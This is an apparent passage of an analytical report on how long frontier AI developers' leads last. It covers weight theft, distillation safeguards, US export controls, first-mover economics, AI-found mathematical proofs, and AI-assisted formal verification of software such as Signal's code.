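### Stolen weights

A follower could also steal the leader's parameters. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try. A thief with the complete parameters has the whole model and needs only the hardware to run it, whereas distillation imperfectly imitates some of the model's skills.

In Gan's equation, a successful theft would immediately reduce the gap to zero. The gap would then reopen, because the thief would have the leader's latest model but not its compute or research staff. With the numbers from the earlier example, half the old 12-point gap would return after five and a half months. This assumes that the stolen model doesn't speed up the thief's own research, an assumption that would become less plausible as models get better at AI research. Even a temporary tie could matter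 a great deal, since it would end the window for every application the stolen model could handle.

### Keeping models closed

A leader can slow diffusion by keeping its models' parameters secret, hiding their reasoning and restricting who can use them. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, halving the diffusion rate δ lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

Keeping parameters secret is not enough to protect a lead. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the parameters of their flagship models secret, yet Chinese developers followed about seven months behind, and American rivals with equally little access kept overtaking each other within weeks. Developers have therefore started protecting their models' outputs too. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a feature that stops users from altering the conversation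 history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful, though an honest customer will get worse answers if a company misjudges who is distilling.

These safeguards may be having some effect. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, Z.ai relied on distillation enough that losing it helped delay a major release. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and Z.ai had other options. That same month it released GLM-5.4, built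 on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models about three times as large.

A leader can go further and not release a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview for its first six weeks. Outsiders then can't query the model, so they can't distill it. But the leader earns nothing from outside customers, and rivals can still reach the same level through their own research.

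### Export controls

Export controls mainly affect the follower's own research, by limiting the chips it can use. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In Gan's full model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Gan chose these cuts as illustrations and did not estimate the effect of actual controls.

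The case against the controls is that China narrowed the gap while they were in force. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when the controls began, and that it had seemingly shrunk to weeks by July 2026. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues more generally that AI leads don't last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in 13 months.

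Both comparisons probably exaggerate the change. The lag on Epoch AI's index has not exceeded 14 months since 2023, so the lead was probably never three years. Broad sets of tests also don't support a lead of only weeks. Abiri's figures are percentage gaps between scores, which are misleading for the reasons given earlier. Even if the lead did narrow, that would not show that the controls had failed, since China might have caught up sooner without them.

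Chinese developers had also found a way around the controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. This suggests that Chinese developers still need American chips and that the controls had a large loophole.

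The American government moved to close that loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if the centre offers companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s provide. According to VOA, some operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the government will decide case by case.

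Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Cornelißen estimates that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until the middle of 2027. A longer interval would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last one, because the lag grows between releases. The average lag is three months more than the release-day lag over a six-month cycle, and six months more over a year-long one. China's overall lag would grow less if another Chinese developer released a better model in the meantime.

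That is quite possible, because the rule affects Chinese developers unequally. Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on Nvidia chips overseas, while other developers also train on Chinese hardware. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese company Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips. But a source told Reuters that the new rule could still delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

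Chan also expects the two kinds of restriction to take effect at different times, with safeguards against distillation slowing updates to existing models first and the loss of overseas computing power later slowing the pretraining of the next generation. Both restrictions affected GLM-5.5 at once, so its delay isn't evidence of which matters more. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of the leading Western developers' systems. If it can, the new rule may delay China only for as long as the switch takes. Otherwise, the lag should grow with the models that Chinese developers are now preparing to train.

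## How a lead turns into captured applications

Followers usually arrive within months, so a leader captures only the applications it can finish before then. In the earlier example, an appliance maker needs its manuals translated, and the window runs from March to September. The company can't do much with a bare model. Someone has to make the model read the company's files, keep the page layout and treat safety warnings consistently, and someone has to persuade the company to buy. If the leader needs two months to build the product, sales start in May.

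The follower needs a product too. If it starts building in September and also takes two months, the leader has the market to itself from May to November, which is still six months. But the follower could spend the summer copying the leader's product and testing it with its own weaker model, then launch in September, as soon as its model is good enough. The leader would then have only four months. The leader's time alone on the market is therefore the window, plus the time the follower needs to build after crossing the threshold, minus the time the leader needed after crossing it. The leader can also start building before its own model is good enough, if the application is obvious enough to prepare for.

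Copying a new product is rarely instant. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) studied 48 new products, including drugs, chemicals and machines, and found that imitators took about 70% as long as the innovators on average and spent about 65% as much. A trailing AI developer can probably copy a product faster than that, because the hardest part is the model, which it is training anyway.

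Some applications need no customers. For example, a company that wants its model to prove a theorem can start as soon as the model is good enough and may finish within days.

### How many customers fit into a window

Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, proposed what became the standard model of how a new product spreads. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time *t*. Those who have not yet bought do so at the rate *p* + *qF*(*t*), where *p* covers people who decide independently of earlier buyers and *q* covers people who copy them:

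d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

Starting from no buyers at all, the solution is

*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*) e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*))

Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, averaged 213 sets of estimates and got *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38 a year. At those rates, which are typical of consumer goods, a product takes six and a half years to reach half its eventual buyers. Software that people can open in a browser should spread faster. If, for illustration, both rates were ten times as high, a product would reach half its buyers within eight months.

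| Time alone on the market | Buyers at consumer-goods rates | Buyers at ten times those rates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1% | 18% |
| 6 months | 1.6% | 33% |
| 12 months | 3.6% | 81% |

If the leader takes two months to build its product and the follower launches at once, a six-month window shrinks to four. In the fast market, the leader then loses almost half the customers it would otherwise have won in that window, because sales speed up as early buyers persuade others. The window between American developers is shorter. The median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is seven weeks. Seven weeks of sales would bring in 5% of the fast market, but a leader that needed two months to build its product would sell nothing before a rival took first place.

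If no buyer ever switches and the leader and follower split all later buyers equally, a six-month head start would eventually give the leader 67% of the fast market but only 51% of the slow one. The 67% may be too high, because Bass's model describes the adoption of a type of product, not a brand. A manufacturer that is happy with its translated manuals may recommend AI translation in general, which helps the follower as much as the leader.

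### What the follower can take back

Applications fall into four kinds, depending on what happens when the follower catches up: prizes that can be won only once, services that earn money only while the lead lasts, positions that the leader keeps afterward, and contests decided by relative performance.

A one-off prize, such as the credit for proving a famous conjecture or the patent on a useful molecule, goes only to the first company to win it. That company keeps the prize after its rivals' models become just as good, so its lead only has to last long enough to finish the task.

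A developer that sells translation by the page earns money from it only while its lead lasts, because customers can leave as soon as a competitor does it equally well or more cheaply. Further progress won't help the leader in an application where performance has already reached its ceiling, such as recognizing a fixed set of voice commands (an example from Pilz and colleagues).

A position lasts if customers or rivals find it costly to undo. Long contracts can have this effect, as can software built into a firm's accounts department. The window determines how many such customers the leader starts with, and the cost of switching determines how much better a rival's offer must be to win them. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader might use exclusionary tactics to hold back smaller competitors.

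In a contest decided by relative performance, such as algorithmic trading, a slight edge may bring in most of the profit. A trading firm could lose nearly all of that income once a rival's model became slightly better than its own, though it would keep the money it had already made. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders may keep dominating such contests with only a marginal advantage. That would require the same company to stay ahead, but the leading American developer has changed too often for this to happen.

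Many applications are mixtures. A new drug starts as a one-off prize, the patent, which then protects a market position for years.

### Which applications go first

A developer with a short lead does best to start with work it can finish quickly. A clear goal helps because nobody has to spend weeks deciding what counts as success. Results that are easy to check help even more, because the developer can run thousands of attempts and discard the failures. If people already want the result, the developer doesn't have to look for a market. Finally, the work should involve few physical steps. A model might propose a new antibiotic in an afternoon, but the clinical trials would still take years.

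Mathematical proofs have all these features, and proofs about software have most of them. Marketing plans are harder to check, since a shop may need months of sales figures to learn whether a plan worked. Followers can also see which applications have these features, so a leader should expect the most competition for the applications it can capture fastest.

Someone other than the leading developer may capture the less obvious applications. Pilz and colleagues expect the range of uses to widen once hobbyists and small research groups can afford a capability, because these groups have more varied interests than companies do. Smaller firms can also specialise. In 2023, several models that were much weaker than GPT-4 overall outperformed it in niches such as finance and role-playing games.

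### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians publish lists of unsolved problems, and a program called Lean can check any proof written in its language. A leading developer therefore knows which problems to attempt and can tell whether it has solved them.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) compares several models on open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He posed many hundreds, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered difficult and significant. Epoch AI let every model try each problem once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem, and accepted only proofs or disproofs written in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

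Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. It also solved three more problems at least once and failed on the remaining 63. Astra was clearly above the threshold for a few problems and apparently below it for most. Epoch AI did not give the other models extra attempts, so they might have solved something with larger budgets. Having to write proofs in Lean may also have held all the models back. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem in 18 pages, and the Lean version of that proof ran to 1.2 million lines.

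By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

In that release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. With that little computing per result, a leader can work through a whole field's open problems during one window. The claimed results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in computer science, and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

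However, claiming a result does not yet secure its benefits. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

Some of these prizes did not require the best model. Epoch AI offered Kevin Barreto and Liam Price co-authorship of any resulting paper because they were the first to get GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem from another of its collections. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could also solve the problem at least some of the time.

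Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from the summer. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later reproduced one of the ten. By then their users knew the problem was within reach, which is a considerable hint. Still, part of OpenAI's advantage came from trying many problems before anyone else did.

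### The contest over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether they allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In August 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in a personal capacity, proved that a smooth flow can do this under the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

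On 1 September, OpenAI heard an exaggerated rumour of this work, that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company then set a new internal model to work on all the open Clay problems. About 100 copies of the model, working together for 50 hours, settled a version of the Euler question without an outside force. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved copies over from the other problems. About 10,000 copies working together found a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the effort began, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean. Even a seven-week window would have been long enough for eleven such efforts in a row.

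According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives told reporters that the cost was in the "millions of dollars". That is more than the prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim. OpenAI also cannot charge anyone for using a published theorem, so it gained mainly prestige and publicity.

OpenAI acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge had the first result on the Euler equations with an outside force, but claimed the Navier–Stokes result for itself. The pair had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or models might have had access to the pair's work. OpenAI denied seeing any of the work before publication, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from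 the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Whether or not this happened, researchers who rent a model from a possible competitor now have a reason to worry.

Both teams also relied heavily on methods that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. OpenAI's 88 hours are therefore a poor guide to how long a problem without such groundwork would take.

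The contest has made mathematicians more secretive and more hurried. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that a mere rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to solve a problem before the original researchers have finished. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. Buckmaster and Alpöge brought forward their release after word of it reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, calling it "AI slop". According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), researchers now use a Lean proof as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they have written a readable explanation.

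A Lean proof also lets a company claim a result without publishing the explanation. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces, is mathematically sound. That result is half of another Clay problem. A committee of five physicists, convened by OpenAI, accepted the proof on 10 November and published the Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the 1,147-page written version remained private. Rivals can probably learn less from a million lines of code than from a written argument, so OpenAI gets the credit while revealing less of the method.

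A Lean check can also miss a mismatch between the code and the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thought the code probably solved the problem.

### A rival takes a bigger prize

OpenAI's success in September did not extend to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI had tried that problem, among others, before moving its resources to Navier–Stokes, and its October release contained only a weaker statement on the same subject. Claude had also attempted the hypothesis over the summer but produced only a lesser result, which Anthropic published.

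On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the 17 million lines of code a day later. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Institute will not consider paying its prize until the proof has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

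Alpöge and Buckmaster also returned to Navier–Stokes. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* describes their 79-page paper of the same day, which claims that a fluid can reach infinite speed without the outside force that OpenAI's proof needs. In late November, nobody outside the team had checked the claim, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. If it holds, OpenAI will keep its priority for the version it solved, but Alpöge and Buckmaster will have solved another.

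### How quickly followers copied AlphaFold

In an older case from biology, the leader kept the recognition but not exclusive control of the technology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, won a blind test of such programs by a wide margin on 30 November 2020. DeepMind outlined its method at the accompanying conference but did not yet release the code. Minkyung Baek and colleagues at the University of Washington used those ideas to build RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate, and made it public in June 2021. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's full method and code a month later. Researchers who wanted to retrain the system for other purposes had to wait until June 2022, when an academic group released an open version called OpenFold.

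DeepMind was more guarded with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. In May 2024 it published a detailed description but offered the system only through a website, with limits on use and a ban on commercial work. Withholding the code preserved DeepMind's lead for about four to six months. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, in September, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which companies could use freely, in November.

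Two of DeepMind's gains outlasted its lead. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had used the model to predict more than 200 million protein structures, and worked with a European research institute to put them in a free public database. A follower with an equally good model would gain little by computing the same structures again.

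### First-mover advantages and disadvantages

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) traces the rewards of entering a market first to three sources. A pioneer may learn faster than its rivals and protect what it learns through patents or secrecy. It may secure scarce assets before others want them, which for an AI developer could mean chips, electricity or exclusive data. It may also win customers who later find it expensive or risky to switch.

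Lieberman and Montgomery also list reasons to come second. Followers can use the pioneer's research without paying for it, and they can wait until the pioneer has discovered which products people want. Changes in technology or customers' needs may make the pioneer's product obsolete, and the pioneer may be slow to respond because it has invested so much in that product. AI followers certainly benefit from the leader's discoveries. They can distill the leader's models, and they can also learn what is possible just from seeing the leader succeed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that, according to Alpöge, OpenAI's earlier work showed him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall".

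Pioneers fail more often than one might expect. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that 47% of the pioneers had failed. Earlier studies tended to leave out failed companies, which made going first look safer than it was. But most of these products spread over years or decades, and a pioneer that sells software to most of its market within a year might do better.

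A small lead can also discourage competitors. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) starts with two firms that spend money to get closer to a patent and can see each other's progress. If one is slightly ahead, it can always match its rival's spending and win. The rival foresees this and gives up at once, which leaves the leader free to slow down.

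A rival has reason to keep competing if it can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this can happen when firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, or when a lucky discovery partway through puts the follower ahead. Both conditions hold in AI. Companies train their models in private and new methods arrive unpredictably, so followers keep competing and leaders risk being overtaken if they slow down. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort fits this pattern, since the company was pursuing a solution that its rivals did not yet have.

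### Why leaders sell access

An AI leader mostly rents out its best model, though it could in principle keep the model to itself and enter every valuable business in turn. Teece (1986) suggests why in *Profiting from Technological Innovation*. An invention usually makes money only in combination with what Teece calls complementary assets, such as factories, a sales force, repair services or regulatory approval. If rivals can copy the invention, much of the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to acquire.

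Teece's best-known example is the CT scanner. The British company EMI developed it and began selling it in the United States in 1973, but had much less experience than General Electric in supplying and servicing hospital equipment. EMI had lost its leading position by 1979 and left the business in 1981.

An AI developer that wanted to run hospitals, insurers or factories would be in a weaker position than EMI. It would need years to acquire the assets, but its rivals' models would catch up within months. By renting out its model, it can earn money at once from firms that already have the staff, licences and customers, and it doesn't have to guess which application will be most valuable. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs took a similar route in January 2024, when it agreed to design drugs with Eli Lilly and Novartis. The two companies promised $82.5 million upfront and up to nearly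 $3 billion more if the projects succeeded. They also had the laboratories, clinical trial experience and sales forces that Isomorphic lacked.

When a leader sells access to its model, its customers do much of the early capture. An insurer that uses the model to win new policyholders may keep them for years, even though it can switch to a cheaper model within a year. Customers can also take one-off prizes, as Buckmaster and Alpöge did with the Euler equations, partly by using OpenAI's models. Wider access also makes it easier for a follower to collect the model's answers for distillation.

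Leaders therefore have the most reason to pursue an application themselves when they already have what it requires. Proving a theorem, for example, takes computers and a few mathematicians. AI research is another such case, since a developer's own staff can use a new model months before anyone else.

A leader has a different reason not to sell to everyone when customers compete on relative performance. If every trading firm rents the same model, it gives none of them an advantage, and none will pay much more than the model saves in wages. A firm with exclusive use would pay far more, up to the value of beating all the rest. But the leader could promise that advantage only until a follower offered the other firms an equally good model.

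## Verified software

AI models that can prove theorems can also prove properties of software. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do, and having a machine check the proof. The proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only some of them.

### How to prove something about a program

Take a simple program that compresses text by replacing repeated letters with a count, so that "aaab" becomes "3a1b". Users need to get the original file back when they decompress it. The specification expresses this as an equation that must hold for every file *s*:

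decompress(compress(*s*)) = *s*

There are infinitely many possible files, so nobody can test them all. A proof builds them up one letter at a time. An empty file compresses to nothing and decompresses to nothing, so the equation holds. Now suppose it holds for some file, and add a letter *c* at the front. If the compressed file begins with a run of *c*, the program raises that run's count by one. Otherwise, it puts a new run of one *c* at the front. In both cases, decompression produces *c* followed by the old file, which is the new file. Adding letters this way can produce any file, so the equation holds for all of them.

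Suppose, however, that the programmer stores each count in a single byte, which holds numbers only up to 255. The count for a run of 256 letters wraps around to zero, and the letters disappear. Testers who never try such a long run won't notice, but the proof fails at the step that adds one to the count. The programmer then has to fix the program or settle for proving that it works on files without such long runs.

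Lean is a single language for writing programs, specifications and proofs, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, argues that a kernel should have only a few thousand lines, so that people can audit all of it, and that others should write independent versions as a cross-check. The kernel rejects any invalid proof, whether a careful engineer or an unreliable AI model wrote it.

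People still have to read the specification, because the kernel can't check whether the specification expresses what they wanted. For example, the equation above also holds for a program that leaves every file unchanged instead of compressing it.

### Why so few programs had proofs

Engineers knew that verified software was valuable long before AI could help write it. One early success was seL4, a verified operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware). In 2015, an American military research programme ran seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave hackers control of one part of the onboard computer. The hackers failed to break out and reach the flight controls.

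Another was CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) fed randomly generated programs to many compilers and found errors in all of them. After six years of processor time, the only errors they found in CompCert were in parts that had not been proved correct.

The obstacle to verified software was the labor it required. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 2.2 person-years to design and write and about 20 to verify. Nine of those 20 went into reusable tools, and the team expected a similar kernel to take about six. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) puts CompCert at about three person-years, and later accounts of a larger version give about six. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical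 proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert, but these are person-years, totaled across everyone who worked on each project.

Verifying the 8,700 lines of the seL4 microkernel took 11 person-years, not counting work on the tools. At that rate, verifying a million-line program would take well over 1,000 person-years. Verified software was therefore an obvious application, but hardly anyone could supply the labor for it.

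### How AI made proofs cheaper

In early 2026, de Moura described an experiment by his colleague Kim Morrison in which Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Claude had no special training in theorem proving and little human guidance. It ran the original library's tests on the new version, then proved that decompression returns the original data at every compression level, for data smaller than one gigabyte. The size limit comes from the way Claude built the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

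This proof covers the Lean replacement for zlib, while most computers still run the original C version. Only tests connect the two, so the experiment did not verify the original. A faster version, with a proof that it behaves identically, was still in progress. De Moura nevertheless concluded that AI capability was no longer the barrier to verified software, though he acknowledged that zlib is simpler than a database or a distributed system.

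The start-up Theorem reported that AI saved a large amount of human time on a different kind of task that year. In its *lf-lean* project, AI translated 1,276 textbook statements from one proof language, Rocq, into another, Lean, and proved that each translation kept its original meaning. Theorem said the project took about two person-days of human work and estimated that it would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. Much of the time was saved because a single rule, that a translation must preserve meaning, supplied the specification for every statement, whereas most software has no such ready-made specification.

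Benchmark results also rose quickly. *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2025) gave general-purpose models 189 small programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% but a valid proof for only 3.6%. On its *Aleph Prover* page, the start-up Logical Intelligence now claims 100% on this benchmark for its own system and 96.8% for Aristotle, a system from its competitor Harmonic. These scores are only loosely comparable with the 2025 results, because specialised systems may make many attempts at each proof, but the benchmark has become too easy to separate the best systems.

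Some verification of real cryptographic code has become cheap too. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced a new proof of one widely used encryption library and the first proof of another library's implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher. The system wrote the internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, for $466.99 in model fees. It started from descriptions of what the main functions should do and a set of facts it could assume, and the fees don't include the work of preparing these.

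### DeepMind's proof of Signal's code

The most ambitious result so far concerns Signal, a messaging app whose encryption protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced on 10 November that Google DeepMind had used a system called AlphaProof Code to verify the core of Signal's cryptographic code.

*AlphaProof Code*, a technical paper by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), describes a system in which one AI agent writes specifications under human guidance and other agents then search for proofs. A mathematical model of the AArch64 instruction set, which many Arm processors use, defines what each machine instruction does. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

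DeepMind proved four main properties. Forward secrecy means someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means a conversation can become private again after an intruder loses access. Authentication lets each person confirm who they are talking to, and handshake secrecy protects the first exchange, in which two people agree on a shared key.

Previous projects had mostly verified a protocol's design, or code that researchers wrote specially for verification. DeepMind verified the compiled instructions that a processor runs, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. This took much more proof. According to Tom's Hardware, about 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the mathematics of the protocol, and 5.3 million connect it to the machine instructions. The guarantee still depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor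 rules that people have to trust.

Human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Agents also audited the finished proof and picked out about 1% of the codebase for people to examine. If that means 1% of the Lean code, it is about 65,000 lines. The researchers spent most of their own effort on specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

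The verification took four weeks. If the paper's nine authors had worked on it full time, that would be about eight person-months, compared with seL4's 11 person-years. But other people may have helped, and the four weeks may not include building AlphaProof Code. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that Signal had already verified parts of its code, which sped up the work. DeepMind has not disclosed what the project cost.

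The proof also covers less than the headlines suggested. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that DeepMind verified a small command-line program linked to Signal's library, and only for conversations between two people. The proof leaves out key generation and, as is usual in this field, assumes that the basic cryptographic building blocks are secure.

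The proofs of protection against future quantum computers are weaker. DeepMind used computational proofs for ordinary attackers, which show that an attacker's chance of success is below some limit. For quantum attackers, it proved only that the handshake stays secret, and only in a symbolic model, which assumes the encryption can't be broken and checks whether an attacker can get around it.

DeepMind found no new flaws in the Signal code it examined. To check that AlphaProof Code could detect flaws, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into test versions, and the system proved that both versions were insecure. The project therefore gave people better reason to trust Signal's code but didn't make it safer.

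### What the leader gained

DeepMind's clearest gain was credit for the first proof of its kind. The public project Signal Shot had already set out to verify Signal, and slides by the physicist Max Tegmark list much the same protocols in the project's first stage. DeepMind's agents ran on Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google seems to have released only around the time of the announcement, so DeepMind probably did most of the work before outsiders could use the model. It is unclear whether an older model would have failed.

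DeepMind gave away most of the other value it might have captured. It did the work for Signal free of charge and published the specifications and proofs. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that it is unclear whether Google will sell verification as a service.

Followers can use the published material immediately. They don't need a frontier model to check the proofs, because Lean is free and its kernel runs on ordinary computers. DeepMind's model of the AArch64 instructions may be even more useful, since they could use it to verify other programs for the same processors. They can also train their own models on millions of lines of correct proofs, and no safeguard against distillation would stop this form of diffusion.

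Other companies also publish their work. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) accompanies Microsoft's release of verified code, specifications and proofs for two standard algorithms in its SymCrypt library. Apple has published proofs for two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, in a library that runs on 2.5 billion active devices, according to Luca Reinhardt. De Moura calls each verified open-source component "a permanent public good", because nobody can later withdraw its guarantees.

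Companies have good reason to publish their proofs, because customers and outside experts will trust a proof more if they can inspect it, especially the specification. A company that keeps everything secret can still protect its own systems, but everyone else has to trust its claims without being able to check them.

### The market for verification

A leader could instead charge for verifying other people's software. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and bank software already spend heavily on testing and certification. De Moura expects verified code to cut years of certification work to weeks, which would make a verification service very valuable. But he gives no example of a regulator moving that fast, and a regulator may still want to examine the specification, the hardware and how people use the product.

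The leading AI developers would face many competitors. Harmonic and Logical Intelligence both sell specialised provers, and Logical Intelligence says its system has contributed more than 12,000 lines to cryptographic libraries for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. De Moura lists ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, among the developers whose mathematical AI systems use Lean, so Chinese followers already have experience with the same tools.

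Proofs are also unusually easy to buy from an unfamiliar supplier. A bank that buys ordinary software has to consider the seller's reputation, because it can't find every hidden fault. If it buys a proof of a specification it already trusts, it can check the proof by running the kernel. A follower that charges less can therefore compete with a well-known leader once the follower's models are good enough to produce such proofs, and the leader's early customers have little reason to stay.

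Suppliers that help customers write specifications should be harder to replace, because a new supplier would have to learn again how the customer's systems work and which failures matter most. This advantage goes to whoever worked with the customer, and that may be a consultant renting the leader's model.

### What remains scarce

DeepMind's experience suggests that specifying what software should do will be a bigger obstacle to verification than proving that the software does it. An encryption standard defines fairly precisely what the code should do, but a hospital's appointment system has no such standard, and its doctors, receptionists and managers may disagree about what counts as correct. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one, but someone still has to decide what the slow program should do.

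Engineers who know the tools are scarce too. *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, by the company Runtime Verification, describes libraries that wouldn't work together because each required a different version of Lean. The tools the company used to translate Rust programs into Lean also handled only part of the Rust language. Better models may eventually fix such problems themselves, but for now experienced teams have an advantage.

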